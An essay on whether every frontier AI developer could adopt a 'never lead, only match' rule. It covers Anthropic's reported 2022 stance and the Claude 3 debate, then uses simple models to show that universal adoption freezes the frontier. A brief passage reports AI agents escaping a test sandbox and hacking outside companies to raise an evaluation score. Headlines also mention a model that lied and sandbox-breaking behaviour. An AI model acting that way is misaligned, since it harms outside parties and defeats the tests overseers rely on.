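# Can every AI developer adopt a "never lead, only match" rule?

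## Where the rule comes from and what it was meant to achieve

Frontier AI developers are companies that train general-purpose AI models at or near the highest level of capability anyone has reached. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic are the best known. Some people who want AI built cautiously have proposed that a careful developer may match the strongest existing models but must never be the first to exceed them. This is the "never lead, only match" rule, or the match-only rule for short.

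A few terms make the rule exact. The frontier is the highest capability level that any developer has reached at a given time. The leader is the developer whose model sets that level, and a follower is a developer that obeys the match-only rule while another developer sets the frontier. Suppose for the moment that one number could measure capability, with the leader's model at 100 and the follower's at 80. The follower may climb to 100 and then has to stop. When the leader reaches 110, the follower may climb to 110. The follower's ceiling moves only when somebody else moves it. (No single number does measure capability, which matters a good deal once people try to decide whether a particular model broke the rule.)

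### Why a cautious developer would follow closely

The rule is a response to a dilemma that Anthropic has described facing. Former OpenAI employees founded the company in 2021 to do safety research on large models. In 2023 Anthropic argued that such research needs very capable systems, because the most serious problems might appear only in systems near human level and because some safety methods work only on large models. In one such method, debate, models argue opposing sides of a question so that a judge can spot the flaws. A laboratory that works only with small models can't develop a method like that or learn where it fails. Anthropic also acknowledged that research done for safety's sake could speed up the deployment of dangerous technology.

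A cautious developer also wants influence. A commenter called Mjreard, replying to Miller (2024) in *Anthropic Announces new S.O.T.A. Claude 3*, thought part of Anthropic's plan was to become a serious player in the industry so that other companies might copy its safety practices or governments might write them into policy. On this view, a company without desirable products has little bargaining power.

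The concern that weighs against both is that a new best model makes rivals hurry, because it shows them what is possible and threatens to take their customers. The standard example is OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022, to which Google reacted with some urgency. In an interview the following year, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave his company credit for not having caused that acceleration, and he thought Google's reaction might matter ten times more than anything else.

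The "match, never exceed" rule was meant to let a developer do safety research and have influence without accelerating AI development. A model as capable as the leader's is about as useful for safety research, and it keeps the company in business and in discussions with policymakers. Because another developer has already reached that level, a matching model reveals little about what is possible and doesn't displace the leader. The argument relies heavily on the premise that the frontier would be just as advanced without the follower. That premise is weaker than it looks, because a leader with a close competitor may release its next model sooner than a leader with none, even if the competitor never overtakes it.

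### What Anthropic's chief executive told people in 2022

The fullest description of such a policy comes from Gwern, a pseudonymous writer on AI, in the comments under *Anthropic release Claude 3, claims greater than GPT-4*. This March 2024 post appeared on the Alignment Forum, a discussion site for AI safety researchers. Gwern recalled talking with Amodei at some length in late October 2022, about a month before ChatGPT's release. As Gwern understood the policy, Anthropic would invest heavily in larger models and build some at or past the frontier for its own safety research. It would offer customers only "second-best models" and catch up only after another company raised the standard. Gwern understood the aim as staying relevant without feeding a race.

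Gwern thought that Anthropic's early releases fitted this account. Claude 2 stayed substantially weaker than OpenAI's GPT-4, although for a long time it could take in more text at once than any other decent model. Anthropic's own history also supports the account. The company trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022, used it for safety research instead of releasing it, and began deploying it once the gap to the best public models had narrowed. This is decent evidence of a practice, which is weaker than a promise.

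Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic, reportedly heard something closer to a promise from Amodei. According to *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, a short post on the Effective Altruism Forum, Amodei gave him the impression that Anthropic had committed "to not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch". This is a second-hand account of what Moskovitz took Amodei to mean. The word "meaningfully" also permits small advances, and "with a launch" allows Anthropic to train any model it doesn't release.

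The two accounts describe somewhat different rules. Gwern's version keeps public releases a step behind the best but doesn't limit training. Moskovitz's reported version lets a release match the best or even slightly surpass it. The match-only rule defined above is stricter than either in one respect, because it limits the capability of every model a developer trains, released or not.

Evan Hubinger, who now heads Anthropic's alignment stress-testing team and posts in his own name, remembers no such rule. He wrote in the same thread that when he was trying to understand Anthropic's strategy before joining, he never got the impression that the company wouldn't advance the state of the art. He came away with a vaguer impression that it would think carefully about when to release models and try to advance capabilities for the purpose of safety work. He later attributed the confusion to an honest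 miscommunication that grew as people repeated it. Other participants rejected this explanation, and one reported that a different Anthropic employee had described the idea as widespread in 2022.

These recollections could all be accurate. An executive may describe a present intention firmly to an investor and loosely to a prospective employee, and each may remember the tone better than the words. Gwern was also writing about seventeen months after the conversation. Still, two people independently remembered a limit on releases, and Anthropic's handling of the first Claude fits their accounts. Anthropic probably held releases back in 2022, and Amodei probably said so in private. It is far less certain that he promised to keep doing so.

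Nobody has produced a public written pledge by Anthropic to stay off the frontier. The sharpest critic in the Claude 3 thread conceded that, to the best of their knowledge, Anthropic had never publicly said it would. In *On Claude 3.0*, the blogger Zvi (2024) remembered hearing of the promise many times but could not find a source. In *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, the idea was described as Anthropic's "vibe around 2022" but "not a hard public commitment".

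Amodei's public statements were softer. On a podcast of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technology, he said that Anthropic shouldn't race ahead or build models far bigger than other organisations were building, and that it should do its safety work on models "reasonably close to state of the art". In the interview about the acceleration after ChatGPT, he said that Anthropic had since done a lot "to stay on the frontier". One participant in the thread suggested that sympathetic listeners had heard "stay behind the frontier" when the statements were closer to "stay on the frontier". That seems plausible, but "on the frontier" does little to distinguish leading from matching, since it describes both the leader and a follower that has caught up.

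Investors seem to have heard something different. The critic in the thread quoted a leaked Anthropic pitch deck, which predicted that the companies training the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up". The critic took this to mean that Anthropic was racing. Gwern disagreed, because a company can be far ahead of newcomers while it holds back its best model. Two companies could also settle into a stable arrangement in which they respond to anyone who spends billions to catch up by cutting prices or releasing a better model they had kept in reserve. The critic replied that a company asking for billions of dollars was unlikely to tell investors it had committed never to sell a substantially better product than its main competitor. Gwern answered that OpenAI had raised tens of billions while advising investors to think of their money "in the spirit of a donation".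 Gwern's reading is consistent, but it requires a rule that restricts which models companies release and not which models they train.

### The Claude 3 launch

On 4 March 2024 Anthropic announced Claude 3, a family of three models, the largest named Opus. *The new Claude 3 model family from Anthropic* (Willison, 2024) called the launch "a really big deal" because no other model had beaten GPT-4 so consistently on benchmarks in the year since OpenAI released it, though the scores were Anthropic's own. Anthropic described Opus as "leading the frontier of general intelligence" and hypothesized that being at the frontier is the most effective way to steer AI towards good outcomes for society. This startled readers who believed in a "second-best" policy.

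Whether Opus raised the frontier was less clear than the announcement suggested. *Anthropic release Claude 3, claims greater than GPT-4* pointed out that Anthropic had mostly compared Opus with the original GPT-4 of March 2023, not with the improved GPT-4 Turbo models that OpenAI already sold. Anthropic's own footnote acknowledged higher scores for a newer Turbo model, which beat Opus on every benchmark for which both had results. The likely exception was GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. Nobody had published a GPQA score for the newer GPT-4 models, but Opus was probably ahead of them all, according to the same piece.

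Independent tests in the first days came out close. A commenter who ran 267 word-grouping puzzles from the *New York Times* gave GPT-4 Turbo 31.0 and Opus 27.3. Understanding AI's *Claude 3* reported that Opus did better than GPT-4 on some tests and worse on others, and declined to pick a winner. One participant had argued from the benchmarks that Claude 3 did not substantially advance the frontier, but after using it for a full day thought that it advanced the frontier "at least a little", notably in coding and mathematical reasoning. *The king is dead* (Willison, 2024) recorded that by 27 March Opus had also passed GPT-4 on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare answers from two unnamed models and vote for the better one.

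Opus roughly matched the frontier on benchmarks and moved slightly past it in users' votes. Under Moskovitz's reported wording, a defender could say that Anthropic had kept its word because the advance was hardly "meaningful", but under Gwern's wording it had not, because a model that competes for first place isn't second-best. The critic in the thread argued that Anthropic had misled people whichever measure was used. If Opus didn't outperform its peers, the announcement was misleading; if it did, Anthropic had misled the people it had allowed to expect restraint. The second charge was more serious, because some of those people may have supported Anthropic or taken jobs there because they expected that restraint.

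Defenders replied that Anthropic had made its intentions clear in September 2023, when it published its Responsible Scaling Policy. The policy allowed Anthropic to advance as long as its safeguards against misuse, theft or loss of control of a model kept pace. The critic answered that the text was equally consistent with staying behind, so nobody who already believed in the older policy would have noticed a change. The critic seems right on this point, since a developer can adopt a limit based on danger, a limit based on rank, or both. As a reader noted in the LessWrong discussion of *Claude 3.5 Sonnet*, the early policy even excluded rivals' models from its baseline for judging risk. Another company's dangerous release therefore did not justify a similar one from Anthropic, whereas the match-only rule would have let Anthropic match it.

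People also disagreed about whether the launch had sped anything up, the harm the rule was meant to prevent. Zvi judged that OpenAI was now under much more pressure to release its next model quickly, though he thought that Claude 3 was at most a modest improvement and that an ideally careful Anthropic would have held back only somewhat more. A contributor to *Was Releasing Claude 3 Net Negative* reasoned that because Claude 3 wasn't far past the frontier, OpenAI had less cause for drastic changes. Someone else argued that close competition could slow the leader, because investors who can't tell which company will win divide their money and a company with near-equals can't charge monopoly prices. None of them had direct evidence of how OpenAI responded. The competition Zvi feared was for prestige and market share, and a model that only matched the frontier could produce much of that too.

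Anthropic does not follow the rule today. When it released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, a commenter on *Claude 3.5 Sonnet* reported having asked the company whether it had a policy against releasing models significantly beyond the state of the art. By this second-hand account, Anthropic said no, and said it believed Claude 3 had been noticeably beyond the state of the art at its release. It has since released more models that lead on some measures. According to *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, its current safety policy no longer commits it to withhold potentially unsafe models if another company has released such models first. "Never lead, only match" is therefore a proposal for what cautious developers should do, with an uncertain precedent in one company's conduct around 2022.

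In that precedent, Anthropic could wait because OpenAI wasn't waiting. Gwern's version is explicit that someone else raises the standard and Anthropic catches up. But people who admire the rule would presumably like OpenAI and Google to adopt it as well. If they did, each of the three would be waiting for one of the other two to move first.

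## What follows if every developer obeys the rule

If every developer follows the match-only rule, each waits for the others and the frontier stops advancing. We can prove this by stating the rule mathematically, and we can use the same method to work out what happens in the more realistic case where only some developers adopt it.

### The rule and the frozen frontier

Let $c_i(t)$ stand for the capability of developer $i$'s best model at time $t$, on the same imaginary single scale as before. Time moves in steps of, say, a few months. The frontier is then:

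$$F(t) = \max_i c_i(t)$$

The match-only rule limits where each developer may be one step later:

$$c_i(t+1) \le \max\Big(c_i(t),\ \max_{j \ne i} c_j(t)\Big)$$

Under the formula, a developer's next model may be no more capable than the best existing model, whether its own or someone else's. The formula includes the developer's own level because otherwise a leader at 100 whose nearest rival stood at 95 would have to discard its best model.

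The rule also compares a developer's next model with what others have already built. If developers could match each other's *next* models instead, two could jump from 100 to 110 on the same day, and each could claim to have only matched the other.

A developer's own level and the highest level among the others together cover everybody, so the right-hand side of the rule is just $F(t)$. The proof that universal adoption freezes the frontier then takes two lines:

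1. If every developer obeys, every $c_i(t+1)$ is at most $F(t)$, so $F(t+1) \le F(t)$.
2. The leader still has the model it had, so $F(t+1) \ge F(t)$, and therefore $F(t+1) = F(t)$.

The same argument works at every later step, so the frontier stays wherever it was when the last developer adopted the rule. (The second line assumes that developers don't lose capabilities they have reached. If they could, the frontier might fall, but it still couldn't rise.)

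Suppose developers A, B and C start at 100, 95 and 80, and each could gain 10 points per step if nothing held it back.

| Step | A | B | C | Frontier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 95 | 80 | 100 |
| 1 | 100 | 100 | 90 | 100 |
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 3 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

B could have reached 105 at the first step but has to stop at 100. C needs two steps to catch up. After that, nobody may move up. Without the rule, A would have reached 130 by step 3.

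Some progress therefore continues for a while after every developer adopts the rule. The average capability of the three developers rises from about 92 to 100, and the number with a frontier model rises from one to three. Someone who worries mainly about theft or misuse of the strongest models might dislike the second change, since three organisations now have to guard such a model instead of one.

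Computer scientists use a very similar procedure when machines in a network have to agree on the largest number any of them holds. Each machine repeatedly compares its number with its neighbours' and takes the largest. *Distributed Finite Time Termination of Ratio Consensus for Averaging* (2017) proves that a machine holding the maximum keeps it in every later round, even if messages arrive late. The proof works because each update includes the machine's own previous number; $c_i(t)$ plays the same role in the match-only rule. In a variant from *Secure and Privacy-Preserving Consensus* (2017), machines move only part of the way towards a larger number in each round but still converge on the highest starting value. Machines that copy the maximum outright can finish quickly. *Finite-time and Asymptotic Convergence of Distributed Averaging and Maximizing Algorithms* (2012) gives an upper limit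 on the number of steps for networks that link each machine to its nearest neighbours.

For AI developers, this means that if some are slow to catch up, or learn late what rivals have built, the levelling takes longer but ends at the same level. The comparison is imperfect because the machines must copy the largest number, whereas the match-only rule allows a developer to catch up but doesn't require it. C might run out of money and stay at 80 forever, and the frontier would still not move.

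### Which conditions conflict

The proof shows that if "obeys" has the meaning defined above, the frontier can't rise while everyone obeys the rule, whatever else happens. The frontier also can't rise without somebody leading, because a rise in the frontier means that somebody has gone past it. So a rising frontier is incompatible with either condition alone, not just with both together.

A real choice of two out of three appears once obeying the rule is separate from having adopted it. The conditions are then:

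- every developer that has adopted the rule obeys it;
- the frontier rises;
- no holdout is left to do the leading.

If all adopters obey the rule and the frontier still rises, a developer that hasn't adopted it is leading. By Gwern's account of Anthropic's policy, this was roughly the situation in 2022. If every developer adopts the rule and obeys it, the frontier stops rising. If every developer adopts the rule and the frontier still rises, at least one of them has broken it.

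If every developer able to advance the frontier claimed to follow the rule and the best models kept improving, at least one of those claims would be false. An observer could conclude this without inspecting any company's internal decisions. Finding out which company had broken the rule would take more work, and people can disagree about whether the frontier moved at all, as the argument over Claude 3 showed.

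### Three meanings of "cannot be adopted by everyone"

Every developer can obey the rule at the same time, because a developer can always obey it by staying where it is. The objection that the rule "cannot be adopted by everyone" is therefore false if it means that the rule contradicts itself. A rule that required each developer to stay strictly *behind* the best model would be contradictory, because whoever has the best model can't be behind it. The match-only rule avoids this contradiction because it permits ties.

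The objector might instead mean that the rule defeats its purpose once everyone adopts it. Whether it does depends on the purpose. A follower that stays close to the frontier to do safety research, Anthropic's stated reason in 2023, needs other developers to keep building more capable systems. If every developer follows the rule, the follower's models are as good as anyone's and it can keep its customers, but the more capable systems it hoped to study never arrive. The rule therefore fails as a way to keep up with a moving frontier, but this matters less than it might seem, because research on controlling more dangerous systems is less urgent if nobody builds them.

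If the rule's purpose is restraint, universal adoption achieves it completely. Anthropic has since taken a similar view of slowdowns in general, writing in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that an effective slowdown would likely be a good thing and that it expected to slow or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. A developer that holds this view should be pleased by a frozen frontier, though it might object to the level at which the frontier froze. The proof holds whether the best model stands at 100 or 300, so the frontier freezes at whatever level developers have reached when the last holdout adopts the rule. That level could be far short of anything dangerous or well past it.

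A third possible meaning is that universal adoption wouldn't last, because some developer would be tempted to break the rule. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) described AI leaders as increasingly agreed that the pace of progress might soon demand a slowdown, but also that no single lab could afford to slow down alone. Whether a freeze would survive that pressure depends on incentives, which the algebra doesn't cover. A rule can be consistent and do what its supporters want while everyone follows it, yet still collapse quickly.

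People who dispute whether the rule is "universalizable" probably misunderstand each other partly because the word has these different meanings. The claim of contradiction is the easiest to refute, but refuting it doesn't address the worry about incentives.

### When some developers hold out

Partial adoption gives quite different results. Suppose five developers all start at 100 points. Without restraint, A could advance 15 points a year, B 14, C 12, D 10 and E 8. These speeds are assumed to be fixed for now.

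With no rule in place, the frontier rises at 15 points a year, because A sets it. If E adopts the rule, the frontier still rises at 15. The same is true if D, C and B then adopt it as well. In general, if $H$ is the set of holdouts and $s_i$ is the speed of developer $i$, then

$$\text{pace} = \max_{i \in H} s_i$$

and the pace is zero when $H$ is empty. The fastest holdout sets the pace, so the order in which developers adopt the rule makes a large difference along the way.

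| Number of adopters | Pace if the slowest adopt first | Pace if the fastest adopt first | Years to reach 160 if the fastest adopt first |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 15 | 15 | 4.0 |
| 1 | 15 | 14 | 4.3 |
| 2 | 15 | 12 | 5.0 |
| 3 | 15 | 10 | 6.0 |
| 4 | 15 | 8 | 7.5 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | never |

The last column shows how long the frontier takes to reach a capability of 160, supposing that people regard that level as dangerous. The frontier gets there three and a half years later if the four fastest developers adopt the rule, but no later if only the four slowest do. Persuading the four fastest would be an extraordinary diplomatic achievement.

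When the last holdout adopts the rule, the pace falls from that developer's own speed to zero. The drop is 15 points a year if the last holdout is A and 8 if it is E, so a slow developer's adoption can matter. If the five adopted the rule in random order, E would come last one time in five, and its decision would then stop the frontier from rising. The other four times, E's decision would not affect the pace.

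Slower developers also give up very little by adopting the rule while A refuses to. B can advance only 14 points a year, so it would fall behind A even without the rule. The rule constrains B only at the start, when all five are level and B has to wait briefly for A to go first. A public commitment to the rule by a developer well behind the leader is therefore weak evidence of restraint, because the rule would constrain that developer only if it gained the ability to lead.

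Developers have little incentive to adopt the rule alone, because one developer's adoption has little or no effect on the pace. In the example, adoption by B, C, D or E alone would leave the pace at 15, while adoption by A alone would make B the front-runner and reduce the pace to 14, a drop of about 7%. Anthropic made a similar observation about a pause by one lab, which in its view "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider deliberation that it thinks is missing. If all five developers adopt the rule, however, the pace falls to zero.

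Weitzman (2015) studied a similar problem in climate policy, which he called a "free-driver" problem. Reflecting sunlight away from the Earth may be so cheap that the country most in favour of doing it could set the temperature for everyone, however much the other countries held back. That country closely resembles the fastest holdout, except that it would stop once the planet was as cool as it wanted, while nothing in the five-developer example makes A stop. Weitzman suggested that countries decide collectively by supermajority vote, which makes sense because the less eager countries couldn't change the outcome by holding back voluntarily.

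Starting all five developers at the same level also hides what happens when a laggard doesn't adopt the rule. Suppose A, B and C are again at 100, 95 and 80, and only A and B adopt it. C can't raise the frontier at first, so for two steps everything happens as it would if all three had adopted the rule. By then C has reached 100, and at the third step it moves to 110, which allows A and B to follow. The partial freeze caused a delay equal to C's gap divided by its speed (20 points at 10 points per step), and it left the one developer that hadn't accepted any restraint in the lead. Anthropic worries about this outcome when it warns that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it lets the least cautious actors catch up. So "every developer able to raise the frontier" has to include any developer that could *become* able to raise it while the others wait, and the longer the freeze is supposed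 to last, the more developers that includes.

### Restraint as a weakest-link good

*From weakest-link to best-shot* (Hirshleifer, 1983) supplied the standard vocabulary for situations like this. A public good is one that everyone can enjoy without using it up and that nobody can be excluded from. Economists had usually assumed that the total amount of a public good is the sum of individual contributions, but the paper described two other possibilities. Under the weakest-link rule, the total is the *smallest* individual contribution, as when each person is responsible for one link of a chain. Under the best-shot rule, it is the *largest*, as when there is a single overwhelmingly important prize that any one person's effort might secure.

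The most capable developer sets the frontier, so frontier capability follows the best-shot rule. Restraint therefore follows the weakest-link rule. A developer's restraint here is the top speed of pushing the frontier, 15 points a year, minus its own speed. An adopter pushes at zero, so it contributes 15. As holdouts, E contributes 7 and A contributes nothing. The restraint the world gets is 15 minus the fastest push, which equals the smallest contribution. If A stays outside the rule, that is zero, even if the other four contribute 15 each.

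*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) applies both categories to AI in much this way. It treats basic safety capabilities and monitoring as a weakest-link problem, because unsafe development anywhere could create risks for everyone. It classes breakthroughs in safety methods as best-shot goods, since everyone could use a method once somebody had discovered it. A developer that follows the frontier to do safety research is therefore trying to provide a best-shot good, and it can succeed without anyone else's cooperation. Its refusal to lead, however, contributes to a weakest-link good and may be worth nothing as long as a faster developer rejects the rule.

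Hirshleifer's theory seems encouraging for restraint. He showed that people undersupply weakest-link goods much less than ordinary public goods, and undersupply best-shot goods more. The intuition is that when the smallest contribution determines the total, nobody can rely on others to cover for them. *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods* (Harrison and Hirshleifer, 1989) tested these predictions with participants who moved in sequence and strongly confirmed them.

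The match-only rule resembles the best strategy in a weakest-link game. According to *Smart contracts and reaction-function games* (2025), a player in such a game does best to match the lowest contribution among the others, since giving more is wasted and giving less makes everyone worse off. If the contribution is restraint, a developer does best to be as restrained as its least restrained rival, and the match-only rule forbids it to be any less restrained than that.

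The matching has a limit, however. In Hirshleifer's 1985 correction to *From weakest-link to best-shot*, each of two parties matches the other only up to the most it would be willing to contribute, and the equilibrium is the lower of the two maximums. Suppose A would slow down by at most 5 points a year, however much the others slowed. The frontier would then rise at 10 points a year even if everyone else were willing to stop.

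Hirshleifer's formula correctly describes how developers' choices combine, but developers might not cooperate as much as the participants in his experiments, because their incentives differ. In his model, a party that contributes less than the others saves its own costs and loses some of the shared good. A developer that breaks a freeze has a further incentive because, as Anthropic notes, whoever continues while others pause "could inherit the lead". A freeze may fit better under "mutual restraint" goods, which the economist Scott Barrett separates from weakest-link goods in a classification used by AI Impacts (2016), a research group that studies the future of AI. Mutual-restraint goods depend on countries *not* doing something, such as using or testing nuclear weapons. Barrett's scheme lists enforcement as a challenge for all of them, whereas coordination alone is sometimes enough for a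 weakest-link good. AI Impacts was writing about governments, but the distinction also applies to companies.

### Whether followers change the leader's speed

The five-developer example assumes that A advances at 15 points a year whatever B, C, D and E do. This assumption is doubtful, and the claim that adoption by slower developers "changes nothing" depends entirely on it.

Economic models of races usually treat speed as something firms choose in response to each other. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) builds on a literature about patent races that goes back to the 1970s, and it describes several recent models of AI competition. In one, by Fudenberg and Koh, two firms choose how fast to advance while sharing the risk of a disaster. Racing can go on forever when the risk is low but not when it is high, and hidden capabilities make it harder to keep to a moderate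 pace. In another, by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, splitting an industry's fixed resources among more firms shifts those resources towards speed. In models like these, A's speed of 15 points a year would partly depend on who is chasing A and how closely.

The effect could favour the match-only rule. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that falling behind drove players towards unsafe development in a game where that choice pays more in every round, whatever the other player does, but builds up a risk of losing everything. If real developers behave similarly, a holdout might slow down once all its rivals have credibly promised never to overtake it. Suppose A would slow from 15 to 13 points a year once it could no longer fall behind. Adoption by the other four would then slow the frontier by 2 points a year, twice as much as if only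 A adopted the rule.

However, a close follower may hurry A along without ever overtaking it. The match-only rule doesn't prevent this, because it lets a follower stay as close as it likes. If so, a slower developer would reduce the pace more by dropping well back than by promising to stop at the frontier.

A leader that stops might also influence its rivals by example. The LessWrong post *What if Anthropic unilaterally paused capabilities* imagines Anthropic halting capabilities work for three months and inviting outsiders to verify it. The post's author thinks this would put enormous pressure on OpenAI and Google DeepMind to follow, partly because the heads of both have said things like "if the others stop, we would stop too". One commenter saw a very low chance that such a pause would spread worldwide, and another thought it would work better later, once more researchers at more labs were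 worried. The author acknowledged that the scenario is highly speculative. If the author is right, the five-developer example understates A's influence, because A's adoption would affect the speeds of B and C as well as its own.

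## How the result changes with what is matched

The match-only rule freezes the frontier because it compares every model a developer trains with the best existing model, on one scale and without error. Actual proposals are often looser. Anthropic's policy, as Gwern described it, limited only what the company sold, for example. Some of the five changes to the rule below barely affect the freeze, while others end it. The examples reuse developers A to E, which all start at 100 points and could advance by 15, 14, 12, 10 and 8 points a year.

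### Matching released models

If the rule covers only released models, no developer may release anything better than the best released model, so the public frontier stays at 100 by the same proof as before. But the rule doesn't limit training. A's best internal model reaches 115 after one year and 130 after two, and its lead over the public frontier keeps growing by 15 points a year.

AI companies already hold models back, but for safety and security reasons rather than to avoid leading. According to Axios, Anthropic revealed on 7 April 2026 that its unreleased Claude Mythos model had learned on its own to find and exploit security flaws that had gone undetected in widely used software for nearly two decades. About 150 organisations received a preview, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly, while keeping Mythos restricted* (2026). In June Anthropic released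 a model of this class to the public as Claude Fable 5, with added safeguards, as Reuters reported in *Anthropic opens powerful Mythos AI model to public* (2026).

The split continued into November 2026. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes two versions of one underlying model. Fable 5.2 is broadly available but blocks high-risk cybersecurity tasks and most biology research. Anthropic answers those requests with an older model. Mythos 5.2 goes mainly to organisations that pass a verification programme, though Anthropic's enterprise customers can also use it through a product that scans code for flaws.

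OpenAI confirmed on 28 September that it had cancelled the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model was expected to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at tasks without human help, according to Gangwar's *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied* (2026), which relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report on the cancellation. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company has an extremely high standard for what it ships to users, according to Mediafax's *OpenAI abandonează GPT-6.1 Astra înainte de lansare*. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra instead on 17 November (Bloomberg, *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release*, 2026).

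These cases make it hard to say what counts as a release. If one outside customer is enough, Anthropic released Mythos in April. If a release has to be open to everyone, a developer could sell a far better model to 150 large organisations and still claim to have released nothing. Public measurements may also miss a withheld model. For example, the research organisation Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmark scores into one number, had no score for the Mythos preview as of 1 September 2026.

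A limit on releases would still do some good. Criminals couldn't use an unreleased model, and rivals would feel less pressure to respond to it. The limit might even slow training a little, because developers would have no better product to sell to fund the next model. But a company can use an unreleased model to build its successor. Zvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* notes that OpenAI had been using the GPT-6.2 models internally, and quotes OpenAI's statement that GPT-6.2 Astra was its "first externally released model" to meet its High threshold for AI self-improvement. That wording leaves open whether an unreleased model met the threshold earlier.

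Some dangers also arise before release. In July 2026 OpenAI revealed that its agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked at least two outside companies to score higher on a cybersecurity evaluation. A rule about products wouldn't have applied to that test.

### Matching rivals' next models

Building a model takes time, so a follower that aims at today's best model will be behind when it finishes. If the frontier rises by 14 points a year and the work takes six months, the follower ends up 7 points short. It might reasonably ask to match what it expects rivals to have by then. In symbols, the limit becomes

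$$c_i(t+1) \le \max\Big(c_i(t),\ \mathbb{E}_i\big[\max_{j \ne i} c_j(t+1)\big]\Big)$$

where $\mathbb{E}_i$ stands for developer $i$'s expectation. The limit is now a forecast instead of a fact, and it partly depends on what the rivals forecast.

Suppose A and B each expect the other to reach 114 within a year. Both then build up to 114, and both forecasts come true. If everyone expects the frontier to stay at 100, nobody advances, and that forecast comes true as well. So would a shared forecast of any level in between. The upper limit is 114 because A would need a rival to match at 115, and none of the others can reach that level in a year.

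So if every developer adopted this version, the result could be a freeze, a race at nearly full speed, or anything in between. The race would have no identifiable first mover or rule-breaker, because the two companies would have arrived at 114 together, each with a sincere forecast that turned out to be right.

Under this version of the rule, the outcome depends entirely on what developers believe about each other, and at present they seem to believe that the others will continue development. When Axios described the labs' dilemma, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition for an international framework to slow development, citing "intense competitive pressure". Developers with those beliefs would probably follow the rule and continue much as before.

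A published trend could supply the shared expectation. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports that GPT-6 Astra tops Epoch AI's index with 166 points. Epoch AI extended its trend line to 1 January 2027 and forecast a score of about 170, with a 90% prediction interval from 166 to 176. A follower that expected its rivals to reach the central forecast could exceed the best existing model by about 4 points, or by 10 if it expected them to reach the top of the interval. If several developers reasoned this way, they would make the forecast come true, and the next forecast would start from a higher level.

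Overestimates make the problem worse. If A expects B to reach 110 and builds to that level, but B stays at 100, A has led by accident, and the rule now allows everyone else to build to 110. A developer that underestimates the others only falls behind until it catches up.

### Matching pace

A developer might instead promise not to *accelerate*. Let $P$ be the fastest pace at which the frontier advanced before developers adopted the rule. Each may then build up to $P$ points above the present frontier in the next period:

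$$c_i(t+1) \le F(t) + P$$

The best of these models can't exceed $F(t) + P$ either, so after $n$ periods the frontier is at most $F(t) + nP$. It keeps rising for as long as developers can advance it, but no faster than the previous maximum pace.

The most recent figure for the actual pace comes from Epoch AI, which found that its index had risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI introduced the first reasoning models. These models work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI sets the index's scale by fixing Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. At 14 points a year, the frontier advances by those 20 points about every 17 months.

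Starting from GPT-6 Astra's 166 points, a pace rule at 14 points a year would permit 180 points after one year and 236 after five. The rule would make a difference only if progress would otherwise be faster, for example because AI systems take over more of the research. If the pace would otherwise have doubled each year, from 14 points to 28 and then 56, the frontier would have risen by 98 points in three years, compared with 42 under the rule. People who worry mainly about a sudden acceleration therefore have a reason to like this version, but it would never stop the frontier before it reached a dangerous level.

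The date of adoption has a lasting effect. Epoch AI estimated that frontier models improved by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and by about 15 afterwards. A pace rule adopted in early 2024 would therefore have kept progress at roughly half the pace that one adopted today would allow.

This modest limit could still fail if the rule defines the pace badly. The pace has to be the frontier's, not that of the fastest-improving developer. A trailing developer that climbs from 80 to 100 in a year gains 20 points, mostly by catching up, and a leader that matched that pace would advance faster than it ever had. The pace also has to be averaged over a long period. Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro set a record on Epoch AI's index on 31 March 2025, and OpenAI's o3 beat it by 2.4 points 16 days later, which is a rate of about 55 points a year.

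### Matching with error

A developer that aims to match the frontier won't hit it exactly, because nobody knows how capable a model will be until it exists, and tests measure capability imprecisely. When the developer overshoots, it raises the frontier without intending to.

Suppose all five developers build a new model each round and aim it exactly at the frontier. Each misses by a random amount, normally distributed with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of one point. But the best of the five new models sets the new frontier, and that model has usually overshot. In the next round, everyone aims at that level.

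To calculate the average rise, let $\Phi(x)$ be the probability that one developer's miss is below $x$. If the misses are independent, all five are below $x$ with probability $\Phi(x)^5$, so the best new model lands more than $x$ points above the target with probability $1 - \Phi(x)^5$. Adding up these probabilities over all positive values of $x$ gives the average rise per round:

$$\int_0^\infty \big(1 - \Phi(x)^5\big)\,dx \approx 1.17$$

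The sum starts at zero because the frontier never falls. If all five new models fall below the target, which happens in one round out of 32, the old best model still sets the frontier. Over six rounds the expected rise is 6 × 1.17, or about 7 points, and the total would typically vary by 1.6 points either way by chance.

The rise is 0.68 points a round with two developers, 1.17 with five and 1.54 with ten, so the drift gets faster as more developers reach the frontier and aim at it. If all five shared the same error, for instance by relying on the same flawed test, the rise would be only 0.40, because there would no longer be a luckiest developer to set the next target. The calculation also assumes that nobody withdraws a model that turns out too capable. A developer that noticed each overshoot and discarded the model would cause no drift, but a company might find it hard to throw away an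 expensive model for being slightly too good.

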